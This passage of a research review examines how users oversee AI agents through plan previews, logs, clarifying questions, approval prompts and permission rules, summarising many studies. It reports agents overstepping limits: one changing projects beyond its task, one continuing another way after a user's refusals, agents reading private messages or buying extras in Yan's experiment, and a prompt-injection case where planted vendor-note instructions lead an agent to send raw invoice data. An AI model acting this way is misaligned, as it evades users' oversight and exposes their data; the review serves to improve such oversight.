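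Practitioners also considered whether a request fitted the task, and 67.3% were less likely to approve one that did not. Permission settings do not always prevent this problem. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent used that permission to change others too. When another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had meant to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users forbid entire approaches as well as single actions. For example, a user could forbid anything that requires a password, not just opening the password file.

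### Plans, progress and records

Some of Apple's participants wanted a plan preview every time, to check that the agent had understood them. Others thought it worthwhile only when a task was long, risky or new to the agent, or involved several websites. Participants also wanted the agent to tell them when it departed from a plan they had agreed to.

Users wanted the agent's actions to be visible on the screen at all times, but generally agreed that they would not watch closely, because watching would not save them much time. Several proposals addressed both wishes. One was to show very little by default and let the user open the details. Another was to explain only the steps where the agent had made a choice, since a message that it is clicking the only button on the page gives the user no useful information.

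Practitioners' answers were similar. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, two thirds said they check the agent's reasoning or logs, but 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs. A person may want a record to search after something goes wrong without wanting to read it as it appears.

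In the practitioner survey, 70.1% said they pay more attention when work is important or risky. But in Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle experiments, risk did not affect how often people opened the fuller display. The experiments involved different tasks and people, so they don't prove the practitioners wrong, but they are a reason to observe practitioners' behaviour before relying on what they say about it.

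Participants in Apple's study recognised that an interrupt button is of little use to someone who isn't watching, and asked for notifications of errors instead. An agent can only send these for errors it detects. It could report being stuck in a loop, but it wouldn't report picking the wrong dates if it hadn't detected the mistake.

### Habit and self-report

Of the practitioners, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

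Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines, and that permission systems should not treat it as a stable preference. This matters because some proposed systems use past decisions to predict future ones. If a user has approved 20 grocery payments without reading them, a system that starts paying automatically would be learning from decisions the user never really made. Some users do have a reason to relax, since 31.8% said they oversee an agent less closely after it has proved reliable, but a log of approvals doesn't show whether a user approved for that reason or out of habit.

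The survey answers also show that people's accounts of their own diligence can be unreliable. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. 73.0% believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. People's reasons for giving up on a display are probably more reliable than their estimates of how carefully they read it, since few would falsely admit that they had stopped reading.

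### Seeing the agent's decisions

People who leave an agent working for hours are away when it makes its choices. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for between under 30 minutes and more than 19 hours. All 12 struggled to work out what the agent had decided and why. They all also said they delegated more when they could see that its decisions were relevant and productive for their research question, and less when they could not.

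One participant's agent sometimes listed the possible decisions with reasons for each, and the participant then followed its top recommendation 80% of the time. This figure measures how much the participant relied on the agent, but not whether that reliance was warranted, because nobody counted how many of the recommendations were right.

Most of the mistakes these researchers described were silent defects. One researcher found by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another noticed that one faulty line of code had invalidated an experiment, but only because they knew the field well enough to suspect the result. A third confirmed that the agent had followed its plan and later found an error in how it had carried out the plan. A summary of the agent's main decisions might have omitted all three errors, since an agent that sets a limit of 20 by mistake may not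 list it as a decision.

Suh and colleagues used the interviews to design Atlas, a workspace that draws an agent's run as a tree of the paths the agent took, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. Their median rating for how well they could see the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. The ordinary workspace also included the full record of each run, so the arrangement of the information seems to have mattered more than the amount. However, nobody checked whether the participants understood the runs as well as they said they did, and Suh and colleagues state that the study does not establish that Atlas makes verification more accurate.

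Six participants continued using Atlas for about a week. One of them had understood from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This case is encouraging, but a controlled study would need to plant many such errors and count how many people found them with each interface.

Interviews are still the right way to find out what to test. Several Atlas users most valued seeing the directions an agent had considered and abandoned, which an experimenter might not have thought to show. Interviews also give designers a shared vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues sorted the features of agent interfaces into 21 kinds of design consideration, and Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, built a prototyping tool around those categories. But interviews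 cannot establish that a display people want will help them tell good work from bad, because that requires comparing their decisions with the correct answers. Cheng and colleagues planted wrong selections in their sessions, but analysed what participants said about them rather than how many participants caught them.

News coverage can make such findings sound stronger than they are. The heise online article *Apple Study* reported that people prefer less powerful but transparent agents to powerful "black-box" ones, but Apple's participants never faced that choice. Cheng and colleagues avoided recommending particular designs and called for controlled experiments. They also warned that their participants were technically minded employees of the company running the study, who may have given answers they thought would be welcome.

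### Surveys of willingness to delegate

Larger surveys reach people outside technology companies. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person judged one task from each area. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than health or professional ones. People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared losing the fulfilment of doing it themselves. In written answers, many said they would let the AI do much of the work but wanted to keep some oversight or the final decision.

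Estimates of how many people would let an AI shop for them vary widely. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers and found that at most 11% would let AI make purchase decisions, even for things like household supplies, though 31% would let it narrow their choices of household supplies. YouGov found that 42% of 1,000 Americans were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that 69% of more than 2,000 US consumers surveyed for the Croud Consumer Index would let AI buy something without asking them to approve the transaction.

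The wording probably explains much of the gap. Someone who would let an agent reorder their usual dishwasher tablets could truthfully answer yes to Croud's question, because the agent would be buying "something", and no to Gartner's, because they had already decided what to buy. Answers also vary by age. According to Practical Ecommerce, 27% of Generation Z respondents in an Ipsos survey of 1,500 US adults would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4% of Generation X.

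Most respondents are also imagining the experience. In surveys by the logistics company Radial, reported by Chain Store Age, 58% of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant, but only 6% had done so. More than half (53%) would require approval before any purchase. The approval figure is useful for choosing an agent's initial settings, but it is weak evidence of whether the same people would still read the approval prompts after a month.

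### Designers' advice

Some designers have published rules for what agents should show and when, although the experiments are not finished. Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, calls a plan preview "non-negotiable" for actions that are irreversible, spend any amount of money, share information with others or make changes the user cannot easily undo. Yocco says the preview should be in plain language and let the user proceed, edit the plan or take over. Apple's participants largely wanted the same, except that some would not want to be interrupted over a purchase as small as a pizza.

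*Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, a later article by Yocco, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Deleting a server is serious and irreversible, so it requires explicit permission in advance, while renaming a file requires only a brief notice or a log entry. The aim is to interrupt users only for decisions that need their attention.

The principle is sensible, but reversibility can be hard to judge. Yocco's table lists archiving an email as irreversible and sending a draft to a client as reversible, although most people can retrieve an archived email and the sender can't take back a draft once the client has read it. The table calls for only a notification and a record to review when the agent sends the draft, whereas the earlier article would require a preview because the agent is sharing information with someone else.

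Yocco supports the advice mainly with cases from practice. At one insurance company, users doubted that the agent had read their police reports. Designers replaced the message "Calculating Claim Status" with separate messages about the photos, the police report and the policy, and Yocco writes that this restored users' confidence. If the messages were true, users learned something relevant, but they would have seen the same messages if the agent had misread the report. Yocco also recommends watching for moments when users ask "Wait, why?", which is a good way to find confusion. Another recommended method, asking people which of two status messages feels safer, measures only how they feel.

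One of Yocco's targets, that users accept more than 85% of plans without editing them, could favour a worse display. In the earlier worked example, only display B would meet it, and B was the most costly of the three.

Researchers have tested some parts of this advice, such as editable plans and more detailed approval prompts, but have not tested the impact and reversibility table in a comparable way. In the closest experiment, by Yan and summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow, while others approved each action or had a model review it. The users' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decisions to them during the day, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

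## Experiments on showing and editing a plan before the agent starts

In the largest experiment on editable plans, people trusted flawed plans about as often as good ones, and being able to edit the plans did not help them judge better. Newer studies have tried better-organized plans, prompts for reflection and clarifying questions. These changed how people reviewed an AI's work, but no study has clearly shown that they help people catch more bad plans.

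### The plan-then-execute experiment

He and colleagues gave 248 people six everyday tasks to complete with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action, such as buying currency. Half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out, and the other half had to use it unchanged. Within each half, some checked every action and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different one, while the others let the agent run on its own. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

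The plans for three tasks were flawed: a pair of currency exchanges, a credit card repayment and a TV repair booking. The plans for setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were correct. Participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and later answered a similar question about the execution.

User involvement did not improve calibrated trust. The average score for trust in the plan was 0.51 in the fully automatic group and 0.50 in the other three. For trust in the outcome, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.66, with no significant differences. Questionnaire ratings of trust in the agent did not differ significantly either.

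People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. Lower confidence would be an improvement if it were concentrated on flawed plans, but the calibration scores give no evidence of this.

### What a score of 0.50 means

With three good plans and three flawed ones, the average score depends on two trust rates:

average score = ½ × (share of good plans trusted) + ½ × (1 − share of flawed plans trusted)

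Anyone who trusts both kinds of plan at the same rate scores 0.50, whether they trust every plan, trust none, or toss a coin.

He and colleagues do not report the two trust rates, but their per-task scores imply them. In the fully automatic group, the scores on the flawed plans were 0.11, 0.21 and 0.10, so 89%, 79% and 90% of participants trusted them, an average of 86%. The scores on the correct plans were 0.94, 0.87 and 0.81, an average of 87%. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.06 and a *c* of about −1.11, so participants could barely tell the plans apart and were strongly inclined to accept them. In the group that checked actions but could not edit plans, the rates were 89% for flawed plans and 87% for correct ones. This calculation does not work for the two editing groups because their edits changed which plans were good.

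A plan's grade only roughly predicts whether the plan will work. The table compares trust with results in the fully automatic group.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | No step to find the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | Unnecessary last step | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | None | 94% | 95% |
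| Flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

The credit card plan usually worked, so trusting it was not much of a mistake. But the strict grading does not account for the main result, which is that trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

The yes-or-no question may have hidden some doubts. Across all groups, participants' confidence ratings correlated more strongly with plan quality than their yes-or-no answers did (0.14 versus 0.06), though both correlations were weak. All the flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so even the one-point gap between 86% and 87% might reflect caution about money rather than doubts about the plan.

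The only real money participants had at stake was a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan and correct result. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models in current agents, which would probably avoid some of these mistakes. Flawed plans would then be rarer, but not necessarily easier to recognize. Because every participant saw a plan, the experiment cannot show whether previewing one raises trust.

### Where editing helped and where it did harm

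Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. The currency plan put both exchanges in one step, but the agent took only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Some participants fixed this by splitting the step in two, and the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. Most participants missed the problem, although a tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

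Edits also damaged good plans. The agent set the alarms correctly for 95% and 89% of participants in the two groups without editing, compared with 75% and 82% in the two groups with editing. Average plan quality fell on all three tasks that started with a correct plan, and on the TV repair. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% with no involvement, 47% with editing alone, 53% with checking alone and 56% with both. These differences were not significant.

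Checking individual actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people who could not edit plans, checking raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so most of those who checked still ended up with the wrong trip.

These results suggest that editing could become less useful as agents improve. A better agent produces more plans that are already good, and users can make those worse by editing them, so editing helps only if users can tell which plans need repair.

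### Why a plausible plan is hard to check

One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". The plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for, so a reader comparing them with the request would find little wrong.

Such a comparison misses faults like the one in the credit card plan. The user had given the last five digits of the card, and the plan repeated them. The agent needed the full number, but the plan had no step for looking it up. This omission is hard to notice without knowing what the bank's payment function requires. Many faults likewise depend on facts outside the plan and appear only when the agent tries to carry out a step.

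Software developers have the same difficulty. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) interviewed 10 practitioners and found that they often checked whether an agent had understood their request rather than whether its proposal would work. One described a plan made impossible by a network restriction that another team had documented deep in its own wiki. Another practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Neither the agent nor a reviewer from outside those teams could have found such a problem by reading the plan more carefully.

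A small pilot study also suggests that people find some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people recommendations from a chat assistant. Six people identified a recommendation that broke a requirement in their instructions, but only one identified a recommendation that contradicted its source. People could find the first error using only their instructions, but they had to check the source to find the second. By the same logic, a plan preview should help more when the agent has misunderstood the user than when it is wrong about the world.

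An agent can fail even when its plan is correct. In He and colleagues' experiment, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan had the top grade. Nearly all of these failures occurred because the agent got details of an action wrong or did not produce a valid action. Agents may also depart from the plan altogether.

He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step, or letting the agent do a simulated run before the user reviews the plan. Either would let the user see some of these faults earlier, but the researchers did not test the ideas. Another approach is to spread the review over the whole task. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that people verified an agent's work better when they could inspect, question and redirect it at each step.

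### Plan modes in coding tools

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the existing code and proposes which files to change and how. The developer can ask for revisions before the agent edits anything. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 coding-agent runs in which poor plans led to worse results than no plan.

Six of the 10 practitioners interviewed said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or skipped past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. This may be sensible for code, because users can inspect the finished work and easily restore earlier versions, but it would be a poor habit with an agent that sends emails, which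 are hard to take back.

Felder and colleagues designed Waypoint to make plans easier to question. It marks each important assumption with the evidence for it, lists the alternatives the agent rejected, and ends each phase with checks that the finished work must pass. Developers can attach comments to any part of the plan and send it back for revision. Sixteen developers who were new to the codebase of a bookmark manager planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

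Developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising the plan with Waypoint and 8.2 with the ordinary plan mode. They used the extra time to make more substantial requests. They asked for tests or evidence 20 times with Waypoint and 6 times without it, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times compared with 7. They also felt more in control, and their average willingness to let the agent carry out the plan rose from 3.38 to 3.88 out of 5.

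With Waypoint, the developers became more willing to proceed, but it is less clear that they understood the plans better. Fifteen of the 16 said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, though their scores on a short quiz did not differ significantly. The quiz had only three questions per session and 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The experiment also could not show whether Waypoint helps people catch bad plans. The researchers planted no flaws in the plans for the developers to find. When agents carried out all 32 accepted plans, every result passed the tests of the requested features, and so did 16 results that agents produced without a plan. The tests did not cover everything, since one passing result lacked planned changes to the web and mobile versions.

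### Prompts to question the plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 participants to review AI plans for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The researchers planted flaws in three of the plans, which had a missing step, a wrong step or irrelevant steps. Participants saw each plan together with the draft based on it, so the study tested reviewing plans but not stopping an agent before it starts.

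One group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the what-if group most often. These two groups differed significantly, but the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the control group. Participants still rated the what-if exercise as more helpful.

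A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. In it, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower in the assumptions group than in the control group. But this analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and the difference between tasks with and without errors, possibly because accurate answers were coded as inaccurate and vice versa. If so, it would support the assumptions exercise. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve this, their study is weak evidence that such prompts are better than a "Proceed" button.

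### Clarifying questions

Answering a clarifying question about one missing fact is easier for the user than finding a mistake in a long plan, but the agent must first notice that something is missing. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including Edwards and Schuster's Ask-or-Assume, often miss necessary questions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) compared coding agents that had a vague description of a problem, agents that could also ask about it, and agents that had the full description. Results differed significantly between these settings for all six models, so being able to ask made a difference but was not equivalent to having the full description.

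The timing of clarification also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the example of an agent that works on a quarterly report for 30 actions before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. The paper tests when clarification helps by giving agents the correct answers at set points, without involving human users.

Zheng and colleagues studied how answering questions affects people. In their main experiment, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a chat assistant. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Of the three recommendations each person received, one met all the stated requirements and the other two each broke one of them. Zheng and colleagues do not report *d′* and *c*, so the values here are calculated from the pooled acceptance rates.

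| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Threshold, *c* | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| Average review time | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people more inclined to accept recommendations but hardly better at telling good ones from bad. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations now matched people's preferences and fewer people asked for changes to suit them. But matching someone's preferences doesn't justify accepting a recommendation that breaks a requirement.

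People were most likely to miss a fault in something the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with such a fault and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere, close to the 39% among people who were asked no questions. In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves. The recommended lock could fit that choice but arrive after the deadline. Similarly, a user whose shopping agent has asked whether they prefer red or white miso may be less likely to read the ingredients.

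Trust ratings for the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown this effect. However, people who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check.

The assistant in this experiment only gave advice, and two thirds of its recommendations were faulty whether or not it asked questions. In real use, good questions should prevent some errors, which could more than make up for the reduced checking.

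### Asking first or stating assumptions afterwards

An agent that notices a gap in a request can also proceed on an assumption and tell the user what it assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of deep research agents, which search for information and write long reports, into three categories: asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing the gap. A response in the third category gives the user no stated assumption to correct.

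No user experiment seems to have compared asking clarifying questions first with showing assumptions afterwards. The closest work, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), describes a method for choosing between asking and acting at once. The method weighs the value of each, taking into account whether the user can correct the result, and it achieved greater task success with fewer questions than the alternatives tested. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, lists experiments with action previews and different levels of confirmation as future work.

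A calculation shows what such a comparison would need to measure. Suppose the breakfast agent does not know whether the vegetarian guest eats eggs. Asking costs the user one minute. If the agent guesses, it is wrong 20% of the time. A user who notices the wrong assumption in the completion report can fix the order in two minutes, while one who misses it ends up with a spoiled breakfast, which again counts as a loss of two hours. If users notice a share *u* of wrong assumptions, the expected cost of guessing, in minutes, is:

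0.2 × [2*u* + 120(1 − *u*)]

This is less than one minute only if users notice more than about 97% of wrong assumptions. If a missed mistake wasted 10 minutes instead of two hours, noticing about 63% would be enough. Asking is therefore safer when mistakes are serious and users do not read reports closely, as long as the user's answer settles the matter. Zheng and colleagues' results point to a drawback of asking that the formula leaves out. A user who has answered a question about eggs may pay less attention to other problems with the egg dish.

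## Experiments on approval prompts before single actions

Even after reading the plan and answering the agent's questions, a user does not know exactly what the agent will pay, send or delete. Many products therefore ask for permission just before acting. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent systems in use in April 2026 did this, but only five of the academic papers they analysed dealt with this kind of approval.

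In the few experiments on these prompts, people approved fewer harmful actions when the prompt included more information, but much of that improvement came from people being more cautious.

### What a prompt can contain

Hossain and colleagues give an example in which the usual approval prompt fails. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

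This request looks acceptable because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. To recognise the problem, the user must connect the attachment with the rows it came from and the restriction they stated at the start. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A transfer to a forbidden recipient would be a local violation, because it would be visible in the request itself.

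A prompt for this action could include up to five things:

- A short description says that the agent wants to send a report to the auditor.
- The exact arguments give the tool, the file and the recipient. They would expose a wrong address, but not the wrong contents.
- The original restriction repeats "summary totals only", so the user does not have to remember it.
- The history lists earlier events, including the one in which the agent selected raw rows.
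- The combined consequence connects those events to the pending action. It states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it.

The prompt must also describe the action the agent will actually take. An agent could change the recipient after the user approves, so Hossain and colleagues' design ties each approval to the exact arguments shown on the screen and checks again if they change.

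### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

The Cumulative Consent Ledger design shows the restriction, the pending action, the history and the combined consequence on one screen. It highlights the events behind the consequence and lets the user open them. It does not show whether the action breaks the restriction, so the user still has to judge that.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each person one of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each person decided on 12 proposals, six harmful and six harmless, for 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, and some took up to 12 steps.

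One group saw only a short description, and another also saw the exact arguments. A third group saw the arguments, the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of events. The last group used the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log. Hossain and colleagues do not report *d′* and *c*, so the values in the table are calculated from the pooled approval rates.

| | Short description | Exact arguments | Full log | Ledger |
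|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Threshold, *c* | −0.75 | −0.56 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
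| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information. The rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, but decisions took more than twice as long and workload was much higher. The log group saw both the original instruction and the history, so it is unclear which of them helped. This matters to designers because repeating the instruction "summary totals only" takes one line, while a history can fill the screen.

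The benefit of rearranging the same facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The effect on speed is a little clearer. Decisions were an estimated 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

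The ledger group approved fewer cumulative violations than the log group (22 of 80 vs. 29 of 80) and fewer harmful actions in 12-step tasks (13 of 60 vs. 20 of 60). But when a violation depended on a link across several steps, each group approved 7 of 30. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. Hossain and colleagues propose a small diagram for such cases.

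The volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, and only 20 people used each interface. Hossain and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory and did not preregister them.

### Discernment and caution

With each richer prompt, people became better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones (*d′* rose from 1.26 to 1.77) and less inclined to approve proposals in general (*c* rose from −0.75 to −0.19).

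The ledger group approved fewer harmful proposals than the group with the short description, mostly because it was more cautious. Greater caution alone would have cut approvals of harmful proposals from 55% to about 33%, but it would also have cut approvals of harmless ones to about 79%. The ledger group was also better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones, which brought the rates to 24% and 86%.

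The evidence for greater caution is also stronger than the evidence for better discrimination. If every decision is treated as independent, which overstates the precision, *d′* rises by 0.52 from the simplest prompt to the ledger, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 1.06, while *c* shifts by 0.57, about four times its standard error.

The average Brier score was 0.067 lower with the ledger than with the short description, and nearly all of that improvement came from more correct decisions rather than better-calibrated confidence. Someone who always stated their group's actual accuracy as their confidence would have scored 0.216 with the short description and 0.155 with the ledger, a drop of about 0.06.

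Half of the proposals in the experiment were harmful, a far higher share than most users will meet. If one request in 100 were harmful, and approval rates and typical decision times stayed the same, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about three more harmful actions per 1,000 requests. Users would also refuse about 58 more harmless actions and spend 4.7 more hours on prompts. That is about an extra hour and a half and 19 needless refusals for each harmful action prevented. This could be worthwhile for bank transfers, but not for calendar entries.

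Approval rates would probably be worse in practice, because approval fatigue develops when nearly every request is harmless. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary how common harmful requests are.

### The software behind the prompt

Every consequence statement in the user study was correct, but in a real product, software has to work out the consequence by recording what the agent does and tracking which files came from which data. Hossain and colleagues tested such software separately on 120 violations and 120 matching harmless actions. It flagged 107 of the violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence to decide on the other six. It also raised five false alerts.

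The monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations with complete records, but only 51 of 80 with incomplete ones. When it missed a violation, a user who relied on the consequence statement might approve the action more confidently than before. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice a wrong or incomplete statement.

With complete records, the monitor seems to have distinguished violations from harmless actions better than people did. A system that blocked every action the monitor flagged or could not classify would let through 7 of the 120 violations and stop 7 of the 120 harmless actions. This gives a *d′* of about 3.1, compared with 1.77 for people using the ledger, although the cases were different. So it may be better to let software block clear violations and ask the user only when the evidence is incomplete. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division of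 labour.

Even so, the monitor can enforce only the restrictions that the user has stated. It would not block a file of summary totals that the user had forgotten to call confidential. A prompt gives the user a chance to notice the omission.

### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let users set permissions for whole categories of action beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this approach with two others in a preregistered experiment. The 113 participants, US residents who did not work in the software industry, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and follow-up tasks.

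The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading private messages. In one group, participants approved or denied every action. In another, an AI model reviewed the actions first, and participants decided only on those it did not allow. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

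People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, the group with automated review blocked 53.9%, and the group with rules blocked 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

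Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, which could have biased the comparison. But the differences were slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points, among participants who joined before it ended.

The rules reduced interruptions from 18 prompts to an average of 10.9. They did not reliably save time, because participants also had to set them up. Total time was 129 seconds with rules and 142 seconds without. A longer trial might favour the rules, since users set them only once.

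### Choosing "ask" and then approving

The rules failed mainly because participants rarely used them to allow or block actions without a prompt. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 attempts at overreach in this group led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 attempts went ahead automatically under "allow" rules.

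The table shows how often participants approved each kind of overreach when a prompt appeared.

| Action outside the task | Decided every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
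| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Part of the gap in the last row comes from who saw the prompts. Participants who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about private messages, so those who did see them were probably more permissive. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because 60% of the overreach in the rules group went ahead even with automatic blocks counted as refusals and automatic approvals as approvals.

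Yan did not collect participants' reasons, so it is unclear why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, or that an action they had marked "ask" was acceptable in principle.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible, because Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, and a traveller might welcome a call to confirm the flight even if the task didn't include one. Participants also had no real bank account or private messages to protect. Yet before the simulated day began, they had answered "never" to 56 of the actions they were later prompted about, and they approved 24 of those.

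In the automated review group, asking at the right moments was not enough to stop overreach. The model flagged all seven cases of overreach and only three required actions, so most of the prompts concerned something the user had not asked for. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach. The prompts described each action neutrally and did not recommend a decision. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions. With participants deciding, 96.9% of the required actions went ahead.

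Participants in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control, despite the difference in protection.

### Narrower permissions

One reason to choose "ask" is that a broad category may cover both welcome and unwelcome actions. Someone who wants the agent to pay for an airport ride but not for lounge access cannot set spending to either "allow" or "never". This does not explain every choice. All the private-data actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

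*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on permissions for agents that use outside tools, compared two kinds of approval prompt in a study of 16 people. One kind let the user approve a limited range of actions, and the other was an ordinary prompt offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". With the first kind, for example, a user could always allow the agent to read files in one project folder, and the system would ask again if the agent tried to read another folder.

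Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with the limited options and in 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. Under the limited permissions, 41.9% of the agent's actions went ahead without a new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred the version with limited options. Before the study, only three had said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 had said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

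The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and counted 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had authorised. The system with limited permissions detected 278, while an ordinary "Always Allow" would have let all 291 through. But the researchers labelled the sessions using the same definition of a boundary that their system enforces, which favours the system. Many of the 291 actions may also have been harmless.

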